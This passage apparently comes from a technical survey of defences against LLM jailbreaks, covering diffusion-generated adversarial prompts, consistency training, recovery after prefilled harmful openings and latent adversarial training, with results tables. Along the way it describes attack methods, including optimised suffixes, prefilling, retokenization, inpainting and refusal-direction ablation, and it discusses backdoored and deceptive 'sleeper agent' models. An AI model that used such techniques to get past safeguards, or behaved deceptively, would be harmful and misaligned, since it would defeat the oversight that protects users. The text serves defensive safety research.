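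Optimised suffixes remained the main weakness, succeeding on 22.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B. Including suffixes in 10% of the training mix cut this to 2.5%, but training took nearly eight times as much compute because each suffix requires its own search.

### Sampling prompts from a diffusion model

MixAT generates all its paraphrases from a fixed list of requests and 40 persuasion strategies. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which Hu and colleagues propose, instead generates prompts from a model of the text people write.

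Their starting point is a more precise version of the gap between a finite sample and everything people might write. Let $\tilde{q}(x,y)$ be the distribution of prompts $x$ and harmful replies $y$ in natural language. The robust loss of a pair is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, and the population robust risk is its average:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde{q}}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

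Training can fail to minimise this risk for two reasons. The training prompts may represent $\tilde{q}$ poorly (data-approximation error), or the search for $\delta$ may miss the worst perturbation (optimisation error). Hu and colleagues argue that earlier adversarial training reduced optimisation error but largely ignored data-approximation error.

They link each error to a kind of attack. An optimised suffix exploits quirks of one model and often fails on others, so they call it model-specific. They call a past-tense question data-specific because it is ordinary language and works on many models, since those models learned from much the same text.

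One way to find data-specific prompts is to start from a harmful reply and look for prompts that could plausibly have led to it. Ordinary language models are poorly suited to this because they generate text from left to right and learn the probability of a reply given a prompt. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can keep the reply fixed and fill in a blank prompt. This procedure is called inpainting.

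Hu and colleagues used the diffusion model LLaDA-8B to generate 1,000 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour in the training part of HarmBench, a public test set. They ran every candidate on the model they wanted to protect and had a judge score how harmful each answer was. They kept the 16 highest-scoring prompts for each behaviour, 1,600 in all.

Training then applies embedding perturbations to these prompts and minimises

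$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x\sim p^{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta).$$

$D_{\text{harm}}$ is the set of harmful replies and $p^{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model most favour the harmful reply over the refusal. The training step then changes the weights to reverse that preference. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ penalises the model for how far its predictions on ordinary conversations have moved from those of the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. In the experiments, $\delta$ had no effective size limit,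 so only the number of search steps (20 for Llama-3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B) restricted it.

### What the bound assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that training on the diffusion model's prompts can stand in for training on real ones if the two distributions are close. They measure closeness by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no prompts. The theorem assumes that the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that

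$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde{q}(y)}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\, p^{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $q(\cdot\mid y)$ is the true distribution of prompts that lead to reply $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to MixAT's size limit. It follows that

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon ,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the same risk computed with the diffusion model's prompts.

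Both risks average over the same harmful replies, so for any given reply they differ only in the distribution of prompts. Replacing one distribution with another changes the average of a function between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between them. Averaging over replies gives the result.

The two risks lie between $-M$ and $M$, so they can never differ by more than $2M$. The theorem is therefore informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1. This is hard to achieve for text because the diffusion model has to give nearly the right probability to nearly every set of prompts, and producing realistic examples is not enough. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, points out that developers typically filter harmful text out of pretraining data, so a diffusion model may have learned little about which prompts lead to harmful replies.

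The assumption is hard to check because the true distribution $q$ is unknown. A partial test is to train a classifier to tell real prompts from generated ones. If its accuracy on an even mix of the two is $a$, the distance between their distributions is at least $2a-1$, so 90% accuracy would mean a distance of at least 0.8. Low accuracy does not show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed. The test also needs a representative sample of real prompts that led to harmful replies, which is hard to collect.

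Serious failures are possible even when $\varepsilon$ is small. Suppose that one in 1,000 real prompts is in Khmer and the diffusion model never generates any. This may add only 0.001 to $\varepsilon$. The trained model could fail on every Khmer request with little change in the average risk, but an attacker who knew this would write only in Khmer. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticises uniform averaging because it can give too little weight to rare examples with a high loss. Its method, WARDEN, minimises the highest average loss over distributions close to the training data. This gives difficult examples more weight but cannot add forms of prompt that are missing from the training data.

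The experiments also depart from the theorem. The theorem covers all the prompts that the diffusion model generates, but training used only the most effective 1.6%. Clipping the loss would guarantee a bound $M$, but Hu and colleagues removed the loss thresholds used in the method they built on because robustness improved without them. The theorem therefore motivates the method, but the evidence that it works comes from the tests.

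### What the DAT ablations show

Hu and colleagues ran an ablation to see what each part of the method contributes, training Llama-3-8B with embedding perturbations alone, with generated prompts alone, and with both. They tested each version on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. The attacks included inpainting, which uses prompts from a diffusion model, and a character-edit attack, which tries 1,000 randomly altered copies of each request.

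| Training | Inpainting | Character edits | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 39% |
| Embedding perturbations only | 88% | 0% | 4% |
| Generated prompts only | 23% | 88% | 20% |
| Both (DAT) | 32% | 0% | 8% |

Embedding perturbations stopped the character edits but hardly affected inpainting, and generated prompts did roughly the opposite. This is good evidence that the two errors are separate problems. Combining the methods kept most of the benefit of each, though inpainting worked somewhat more often than after training on generated prompts alone.

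Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of inpainting, the strongest attack tested, from 54% to 22%. The model still answered about 40% of harmless requests.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 best of the 1,000 candidate prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 worst. When both models answered harmless requests equally often, the first had 78% robustness to inpainting and the second had 39%. Training on a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which was still higher than training on the 16 worst.

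Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the region of natural language that is likely to produce harmful replies. The worst prompts failed to get harmful answers even from the undefended model, so a simpler explanation is that training on them had little behaviour to correct. The filter selects prompts by their effect on the model being trained, so it favours prompts that exploit that model's weaknesses as well as naturally phrased ones. An experiment that chose prompts by their success on other models could help separate the two explanations.

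The inpainting results also overstate how far DAT's protection extends, because the attack uses the same kind of generator as the training data. The test behaviours differed from those in training, but inpainting was a held-out attack for MixAT but not for DAT. The paper motivates DAT with past-tense questions and translation but tests neither in its five attacks, so whether DAT fixes those failures is still unknown.

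### Keeping generated attacks varied

A developer can train a second language model, instead of a diffusion model, to attack the first. The developer rewards the attacker for eliciting harmful answers and the defender for refusing, and trains the two in turn. In principle, this supplies new examples for as long as training continues.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen et al., 2026) identifies two ways in which this process goes wrong. The attacker tends to settle on a few rewrites that earn high rewards, so the defender sees a narrow range of attacks. As the attacks change, the defender can also become vulnerable again to ones it had learned to refuse. Rewarding the attacker for new wording does not solve the first problem, because the attacker can keep rewording the same strategy.

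Their remedy for the narrow range is a grid of 12 risk categories by 10 attack styles, 120 cells in all. An archive records how many successful attacks fall in each cell. The attacker receives a bonus for an attack that makes this distribution more even, as measured by its entropy $H$:

$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{H(\text{archive}+x) - H(\text{archive})}{\max_b\,[H(\text{archive}+x_b) - H(\text{archive})]}\right).$$

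The numerator is the gain from attack $x$, and the denominator is the largest gain that one attack in any cell $b$ could bring. The formula here omits a small constant that the paper adds to the denominator. One more attack changes a large archive very little, so the raw gain shrinks as training goes on, but the ratio does not. An attack in the emptiest cell always earns a bonus close to 1.

The defender also trains on old attacks from the archive so that it doesn't forget how to resist them. Each attack has counts of its recent successes $s$ and failures $f$, which give an estimated success probability of $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. The estimate is 2/3 both for an attack with one success and no failures and for one with five successes and two failures, but it is much less certain for the first. The sampling method draws a random value from each attack's range of plausible probabilities and replays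 the attacks with the highest values, so attacks with uncertain estimates also get retested. The counts decay every round because the defender keeps changing.

Yu, Wen and colleagues report better resistance to unfamiliar attacks and a wider range of strategies. Unlike a count of training prompts, their grid also makes coverage explicit, but only for styles that someone has listed in advance. The attacker also chooses its own cell label, so it could be rewarded for labels that do not fit. Extra training on the format and a later audit reduce that risk.

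### Matching the reply to a plain request

Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in other text, such as a role-playing scenario. If the model refuses the plain request, the developer can train it to respond to the wrapped version in the same way. This is called consistency training, and it uses the model's own responses to plain requests as training targets.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions at Google DeepMind. The output-matching version samples the model's reply $y$ to the plain prompt and trains the model to give that reply to the wrapped one, with loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid p_{\text{wrapped}})$. The activation-matching version uses no replies. It brings the activations on the wrapped prompt closer to the original model's activations on the plain one:

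$$\ell_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{plain}})\big\rVert^2 .$$

The average runs over all layers $l$ and the positions $t$ in the longest ending that the two prompts share. Training on all positions was unstable. If a jailbreak adds text at the end, the prompts may share only a closing marker, so the method has few positions to train on.

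For training, the researchers kept 830 to 1,330 pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. They then applied jailbreaks to clearly harmful requests from the ClearHarm dataset.

| Model | Before training | Matching activations | Matching outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
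| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

Output matching reduced attack success more than activation matching on every model. It also did better on jailbreaks from WildGuardTest, though by a smaller margin. Gemini's attack success rate there fell from 47.2% to 24.0% with activation matching and to 8.4% with output matching. Activation matching generally caused fewer new refusals of harmless requests. The tests mixed familiar and new kinds of jailbreak, so they do not measure how much of the protection would carry over to held-out attacks.

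In related experiments on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong opinion) with Gemma 3 4B, output matching made the replies to the two prompts more alike but moved the prompts' activations further apart. Activation matching hardly lowered the output loss. A model can therefore learn to refuse at an unusual internal state without moving that state closer to a familiar one, and for extending refusal, how the model behaves at that state matters more than where the state is.

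The model's own replies are not always the best training targets. On Gemma 3 4B, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals from the older Gemma 2 cut the ClearHarm rate to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for output matching. Consistency training also teaches the model to treat a wrapped request as it treats the plain one, so a model that answers the plain request learns to answer the wrapped one too. Irpan and colleagues filtered out such cases. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen forms of misalignment a model already has.

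*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) tested consistency training on a simpler change. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, though other splits spell out the same text. Typing the text never produces those other splits, but someone who can feed tokens directly to a model can use them. A search for the worst splits got harmful answers from OLMo-2-7B, an open model, on 40% of 200 requests.

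Training on random splits cut this to 2.0% when it matched outputs and 3.8% when it matched activations at the end of the prompt. The training mix had to include harmful prompts. With harmless prompts alone, output matching removed about three quarters of the final-layer distance between activations for unusual splits of harmful prompts and those for normal splits, where the model refuses, but the attack still worked on 31.5% of requests.

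The protection did extend to misspellings, which ordinary users can type. Eight random character changes raised the untrained model's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5%, while both trained models stayed at or below 1%. Matching activations at the end of the prompt made optimised suffixes less successful on all three models tested, but matching outputs made them more successful on two.

This is nearly the opposite of the DeepMind result. Wolf and colleagues suggest that matching activations is easier to justify when the two inputs are the same text, because the model should then interpret them the same way. A jailbreak wrapper adds words that the model's activations should perhaps reflect.

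They also tested whether more splits could make up for having fewer prompts. With output matching, protection weakened as they reduced the number of distinct prompts, even when extra splits kept the number of training sequences the same. DAT's extra prompts helped, probably because they differed in content as well as form. A developer using output matching should therefore look for different requests before making many superficial variants of each one. Activation matching along the whole reply depended much less on the number of prompts.

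### Refusing after a harmful opening

All of these methods add unusual prompts, but a model can also reach an unusual state partway through its reply. In ordinary training data, a reply to a harmful request begins with a refusal, so the states that follow a compliant opening get no direct training.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with an apology and the beginning of a refusal. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

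The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ shows why this is fragile:

$$p_\theta(h \mid x) = p_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\; p_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training drives the probability of the first token $h_1$ to zero, the probability of the whole harmful reply is also zero, even if the model would certainly complete the reply after that token. An attacker who can prefill the reply, meaning supply its opening, bypasses the only probability that training changed.

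Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 recovery examples, in which a harmful reply breaks off and a refusal $r$ follows. Their loss was

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The harmful opening $h_{\le k}$ had no tokens in half of the cases and between 1 and 100 in the rest. The second term trains the model to keep its original answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$. The value of $\alpha$ was 0.2. Training reduced the success rate of five-token prefilling from 42.1% to 2.8% and that of 40-token prefilling from 57.0% to 4.5%. It also reduced the success rate of optimised suffixes, which were not in the training data, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. Many suffix attacks work by making a compliant opening likely, so a model that can recover from such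 an opening gains some protection against them.

Later work found the problem harder to eliminate. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) tried to restore this ability in models that had lost safety through fine-tuning on other tasks. Its method outperformed the alternatives, but prefilling still succeeded in 44.5% of cases. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn into the middle of a reply. The activations there separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and did so more clearly as the reply grew longer. So models often have the information needed to refuse while they are writing a harmful reply, but they do not reliably act on it.

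Adversarial training does not automatically fix this. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) gave a DAT-trained Qwen2.5-14B the beginnings of 59 compliant answers, and the model often kept complying or produced broken text. They also prove that a loss computed only along fixed replies can be identical for two models, even if one always recovers from a given compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour at each point in a reply can vary independently, which shared weights prevent in practice, but the experiment shows that a real model can fail to recover.

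Their alternative combines recovery with consistency training. The model writes a reply to an attacked request. A frozen copy, which is given only the request without the attack, then assigns a probability to each possible next token at every point in that reply. When a judge rates the reply harmful, training moves the model towards the copy's probabilities. The model therefore learns from openings it produces under attack, whereas Qi and colleagues used openings taken from existing harmful answers.

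The frozen copy is useful for training only if it stops complying after a compliant opening. The researchers can therefore give it an extra instruction saying that the request is harmful and that it must refuse. The trained model isn't given this instruction but learns to behave as if it were. The trained model refused or deflected more often than the DAT model after compliant openings of every length tested, and the combined set of attacks succeeded less often on both base models, though over-refusal remained a problem.

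## Latent adversarial training

The methods in the previous section all start from prompts or replies that a person or program has to write. In latent adversarial training, developers instead perturb the model's activations directly and train it to refuse anyway. "Latent" refers to the representations between a model's input and output.

### Why perturbations can stand in for prompts

If a model behaves well under every small change to its activations, it should also behave well on any prompt whose effect amounts to such a change. To make this precise, split the model at some layer into $f$, which turns text into activations, and $g$, which turns those activations into probabilities for the reply. Let $s$ be a training request, $y$ the refusal that developers want, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on that refusal. Then

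$$\max_{s'\,:\,\lVert f(s')-f(s)\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(s')),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(s)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The left side is the worst loss on any real prompt $s'$ whose activations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of those of $s$. The right side is the worst loss under any perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. Each such prompt corresponds to the perturbation $\delta = f(s') - f(s)$, so the right side includes every case on the left and many others. Training that lowers the right side therefore lowers an upper bound on the left side, even if nobody finds $s'$.

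Searching over activations instead of text is a relaxation in the mathematical sense, because it replaces a hard search with an easier one over a larger set. A text search has to swap whole tokens, but activations vary continuously, so a search over them can follow the model's gradients.

The inequality does not apply to prompts whose activations are further than $\varepsilon$ from those of every training request, and a translated or heavily disguised request may well be that far away. The right-hand side is also the true maximum, but a gradient search returns only the worst perturbation it finds, so this training gives no guarantee even for nearby prompts.

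Perturbing only the prompt's positions at a middle layer misses part of the effect of changing the prompt. The reply's tokens attend to the prompt in earlier layers, so a different prompt would also change their activations by that layer. Perturbing the prompt's embeddings avoids this problem because each embedding depends only on its own token.

### Origins in relaxed adversarial training

The argument comes from work on a different problem. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was looking for ways to stop powerful AI systems from failing catastrophically on rare inputs. Ordinary adversarial training requires an adversary that can produce such an input, which may be impossible. He suggested making the adversary's task easier. According to the notes *low vs high stakes alignment*, one of his ideas was to let the adversary alter the model's activations.

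In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) developed a version of adversarial training in which the adversary only has to describe an input. He calls the description a pseudo-input. One of his examples, credited to Christiano, is a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. An adversary cannot write that input, but it can describe "an input that contains the factors" and ask what the model would do.

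Christiano set two conditions for such a scheme. The model must still be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input without too much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to find a pseudo-input that causes a failure if one exists. These conditions pull against each other. Allowing more pseudo-inputs helps the adversary, but some of them describe situations in which no model could behave well. Hubinger's answer was to weight each pseudo-input $\alpha$ by how likely it is to come up in deployment, so that the penalty becomes

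$$P\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deployment}\big)\cdot P\big(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid \alpha(x),\,x\sim\text{deployment}\big).$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ means that the input $x$ fits the description. In latent adversarial training, a perturbation serves as the pseudo-input. The method has no equivalent of the first factor and limits the perturbation's size instead. This limit is a crude substitute, because a perturbation's size is a poor guide to how likely any prompt is to have the same effect.

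Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) built on this earlier work. It was again motivated partly by concern about deception, since a model might behave well only because it recognises that it is in training. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had already used a similar method in image recognition in 2018, training large classifiers on perturbed activations to make them resist small changes to pixels.

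### The objective and one training step

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the desired output for training example $x_i$. As in DAT, training alternates between searching for the worst perturbation (the inner adversary) and updating the weights. The goal is robustness to unforeseen inputs. Casper and colleagues explicitly do not try to protect against attackers who can change activations directly, so the method was not designed to stop steering, which had a high success rate against a latently trained Llama-3-8B, as described earlier.

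Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used latent adversarial training as a point of comparison for their own defence and published their settings. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$. They combine the losses on the two replies into

$$J(\theta,\delta) = \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big),$$

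which has the same form as DAT's adversarial loss. One training step goes as follows.

1. Run the request through the model with each of the two replies and compute $J$. The perturbation applies to the residual stream at the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24.
2. Use the gradient to find the change in $\delta$ that would raise $J$ fastest, and move $\delta$ a short way in that direction.
3. If the norm of $\delta$ now exceeds 6, scale it back to 6. For example, a perturbation (5, 4) has a norm of about 6.40, so it would become (4.69, 3.75). This correction is the "projected" part of projected gradient descent.
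4. Repeat the previous two operations until the search has taken 16 steps.
5. Hold $\delta$ fixed and change the weights to lower $J$. Assogba and colleagues took four such gradient steps for every search. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights alone.

Training ran for 500 steps. The search and the weight updates together need about 20 forward and backward passes for every four updates, about five times as many as training without a search.

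A model could lower $J$ by refusing everything, so developers usually add a term for ordinary behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues tried two ways of preserving ordinary behaviour in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), both using UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations. With Llama-2, they alternated latent adversarial training with normal fine-tuning on these conversations. With Llama-3, they penalised the model when its predictions moved away from the original model's, as DAT does, and this generally worked better. Assogba and colleagues say they followed the original training procedure, but the objective they print has no such term.

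### Untargeted, targeted and embedding-only forms

The objective of Casper and colleagues is untargeted: the search makes the desired output unlikely and does not care what replaces it. In the targeted form, which Sheshadri and colleagues introduced for a wider range of harmful behaviours, the search makes a particular harmful reply likely:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big).$$

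The difference matters for refusal. Suppose the search can choose between two perturbations, one that mostly produces garbled text and another that often produces the harmful reply.

| | Perturbation leading to garbled text | Perturbation leading to compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the refusal | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the harmful reply | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Loss on the refusal | 6.9 | 4.6 |
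| Loss on the harmful reply | 9.2 | 0.7 |
| $J$ | −2.3 | 3.9 |

An untargeted search picks the garbled text because the loss on the refusal is higher there. A targeted search and a search that maximises $J$ both pick compliance. Garbled text is rarely dangerous, so untargeted training can train the model on states that matter little. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

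Targeted training also requires examples of harmful replies. Sheshadri and colleagues generated these with Zephyr-7B, a model with little safety training, and took the refusals from Llama-2-7B-chat. They perturbed activations only at the prompt's positions, because the search and the weight updates use different replies. By the argument about positions above, this omits part of the effect that a different prompt would have.

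MixAT and DAT perturb only the embeddings, as did Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), who trained language models with targeted perturbations. A text prompt can influence a model only through its embeddings, so this form is closest to what users can do. Casper and colleagues suggest a reason to perturb deeper layers as well. They hypothesize that middle layers represent a request more abstractly, so changing how harmful it appears might take one small shift there but a coordinated change to many embeddings. Assogba and colleagues combine the two forms by perturbing the embeddings and three later layers at once.

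### Early tests against held-out attacks and trojans

Casper and colleagues tested whether untargeted training helps with failures developers have not foreseen. They planted trojans in an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model. A trojan is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. They then fine-tuned each model on data that contained no triggers in three ways: with perturbed activations, with perturbed inputs (or embeddings, for text), and with random changes to activations.

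The image classifier, a ResNet-50, gave the clearest results. The researchers plotted accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under 18 held-out attacks, and latent adversarial training gave the best trade-off at every point on the curve. It improved the area under the curve by 68% more than training on input perturbations did. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a patch on the image, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of a scene. Training on input perturbations often made the classifier more vulnerable to other attacks than before.

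The gains on text were smaller. Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large to spot descriptions of people being injured, and latent training's advantage was 1.1% on attacks written by people and 1.0% on trojans. Margins this small are weak evidence because the researchers chose which layer to perturb by trying several and keeping one that performed well, which gave latent training an extra setting to tune.

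On Llama-2-7B-chat, the results depended on the fine-tuning dataset. After fine-tuning on harmless answers from BeaverTails, latent training suppressed harmful text better than embedding perturbations did but removed trojans less well. With an Anthropic dataset, latent training removed the same trojans better than embedding perturbations did. In some configurations, all three kinds of training made a trojan harder to remove. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their paper is much stronger evidence for the general idea than for any claim about refusal.

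### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted latent adversarial training against jailbreaks. They perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate norm limit for each layer, and combined this with refusal training. Their refusal training raises the probability of a refusal and lowers that of a harmful reply. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. The rates for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs.

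| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised text (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Optimised text (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

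Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against four of the five jailbreaks. The perturbations matter most against the fifth, in which another language model refines the prompt over several attempts. Refusal training alone did not help against this attack, but the perturbations cut its success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%. The training used no jailbreak prompts or prefilled replies, so all five jailbreaks were held-out attacks.

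The Llama-2-7B experiment included a version with embedding perturbations alone, so we can measure the effect of adding latent perturbations there, but not in the Llama-3 experiment, which had no such version. On Llama-2-7B, adding them gave the lowest attack success on average and better scores on two of three measures of general ability, with no extra compute by the paper's count. Both versions took nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while R2D2, which optimises a text attack during training, took 6,558 times as many. The combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure.

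The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. A judge based on GPT-4o scored the replies, and after checking by hand, the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the replies it had marked as successful attacks were false positives. However, the six tests left out familiar weaknesses. When the researchers probed the trained Llama-3 model by hand, it still answered a harmful question presented as curiosity about history. This resembles the past-tense rewrites that began this subject, and it suggests that such requests can lie outside the region the perturbations covered, or that the search did not find the relevant change within it.

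Sheshadri and colleagues used only models with 10 billion parameters or fewer. Two years later, Assogba and colleagues did the same, and latent adversarial training raised safety scores on Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and two Gemma 2 models.

### Backdoors and unlearning

A backdoor, or trojan, is a good test of the relaxation argument because developers may not know the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models, each with a secret keyword that made it answer harmfully. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply to another, both with and without latent perturbations. The perturbations made harmful replies from a separate dataset more likely, and the training data did not contain the keywords.

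A reward model then scored replies to prompts that contained the keyword, with higher scores for safer replies. One model scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with perturbations. The model with the smallest final gain scored −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0 at the same stages. DPO alone strengthened one of the five backdoors, but DPO with perturbations weakened all five. Scores on prompts without the keyword mostly changed little, though one model's fell from 3.6 to 3.1.

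The evidence supports the claim that latent adversarial training can remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger when developers have a fair idea of the behaviour it causes. It does not support the paper's broader suggestion that this solves the "sleeper agent" problem, named after a 2024 experiment in which adversarial training failed to remove a backdoor and could even reinforce it. In all five models, the backdoor led to the kind of harmful reply that the perturbations were designed to elicit. The trojans that Casper and colleagues planted in Llama-2 produced nonsense strings instead, and untargeted training gave mixed results against them.

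Unlearning tries to remove harmful knowledge from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues added latent perturbations to two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The original model scored 62.5%. One of the methods, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly. It reduced the score to 37.4%, and adding perturbations reduced it to 26.9%.

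However, brief retraining recovered most of the knowledge, though the perturbations made it harder to recover. After 20 or fewer rounds of retraining on two examples, the scores rose to 63.0% without perturbations and 55.4% with them. Averaged over both methods and over questions on biology and cybersecurity, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without perturbations and 59.9% with them.

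In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. With summaries of the books in the prompt, the original model had a familiarity score of 0.575. The score was 0.116 after training without perturbations and 0.039 after training with them. Adding perturbations also slightly lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 45.6% to 43.9%.

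### How training reshapes the refusal direction

Abbas and colleagues found that training against perturbations mostly concentrated refusal in fewer directions. They had expected it to spread refusal over many, so that no single change could disable it. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat with the untargeted method at layer 4, then computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless requests in each of 100 pairs. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences vary most.

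| Model | Share of the largest component | Share of the second component |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Trained on embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| Trained on latent perturbations | About 54% | About 20% |

The paper calls the result "concentrated". It also reports that plots of the activations showed less separation between harmful and harmless requests after latent training, and takes this as a sign of a more complex encoding that a single direction cannot capture. These descriptions need not conflict, because they come from different measurements. The plots show how much the two groups of activations overlap, which depends on the spread within each group as well as the difference between them. The decomposition measures how the differences themselves are distributed.

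The table is also consistent with both readings. After latent training, the top two components together account for more of the difference, so refusal is more concentrated by that measure. But the largest component fell from about ten times the second to less than three times, so refusal is more spread out between those two. The requests in each pair also differed in topic, so some of what the components capture may be unrelated to harm.

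Removing the latently trained model's own refusal direction still disabled most refusals. Abbas and colleagues also removed directions taken from other models. In all three models they tested, removing the latently trained model's direction reduced refusal more than removing the original model's direction. The latently trained model refused somewhat more often with the original's direction removed than with its own removed. Layer 14 remained the most effective place to remove the direction, so training had not moved refusal to another part of the network.

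One possible explanation is that limiting the norm of perturbations favors a strong refusal signal over a redundant one. Suppose the model refuses when the component $a$ of its activation along one direction exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can reduce that component to $a-\varepsilon$ at most, so training can secure refusal by raising $a$ above $\tau+\varepsilon$, without adding another mechanism for refusal. Removing the direction sets the component to zero however large it was, so a model can resist every perturbation used in training and still stop refusing when the direction is removed. Abbas and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their findings come from one model and one perturbed layer, so targeted training at several layers may affect refusal differently.

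### Choosing the norm, layers and target

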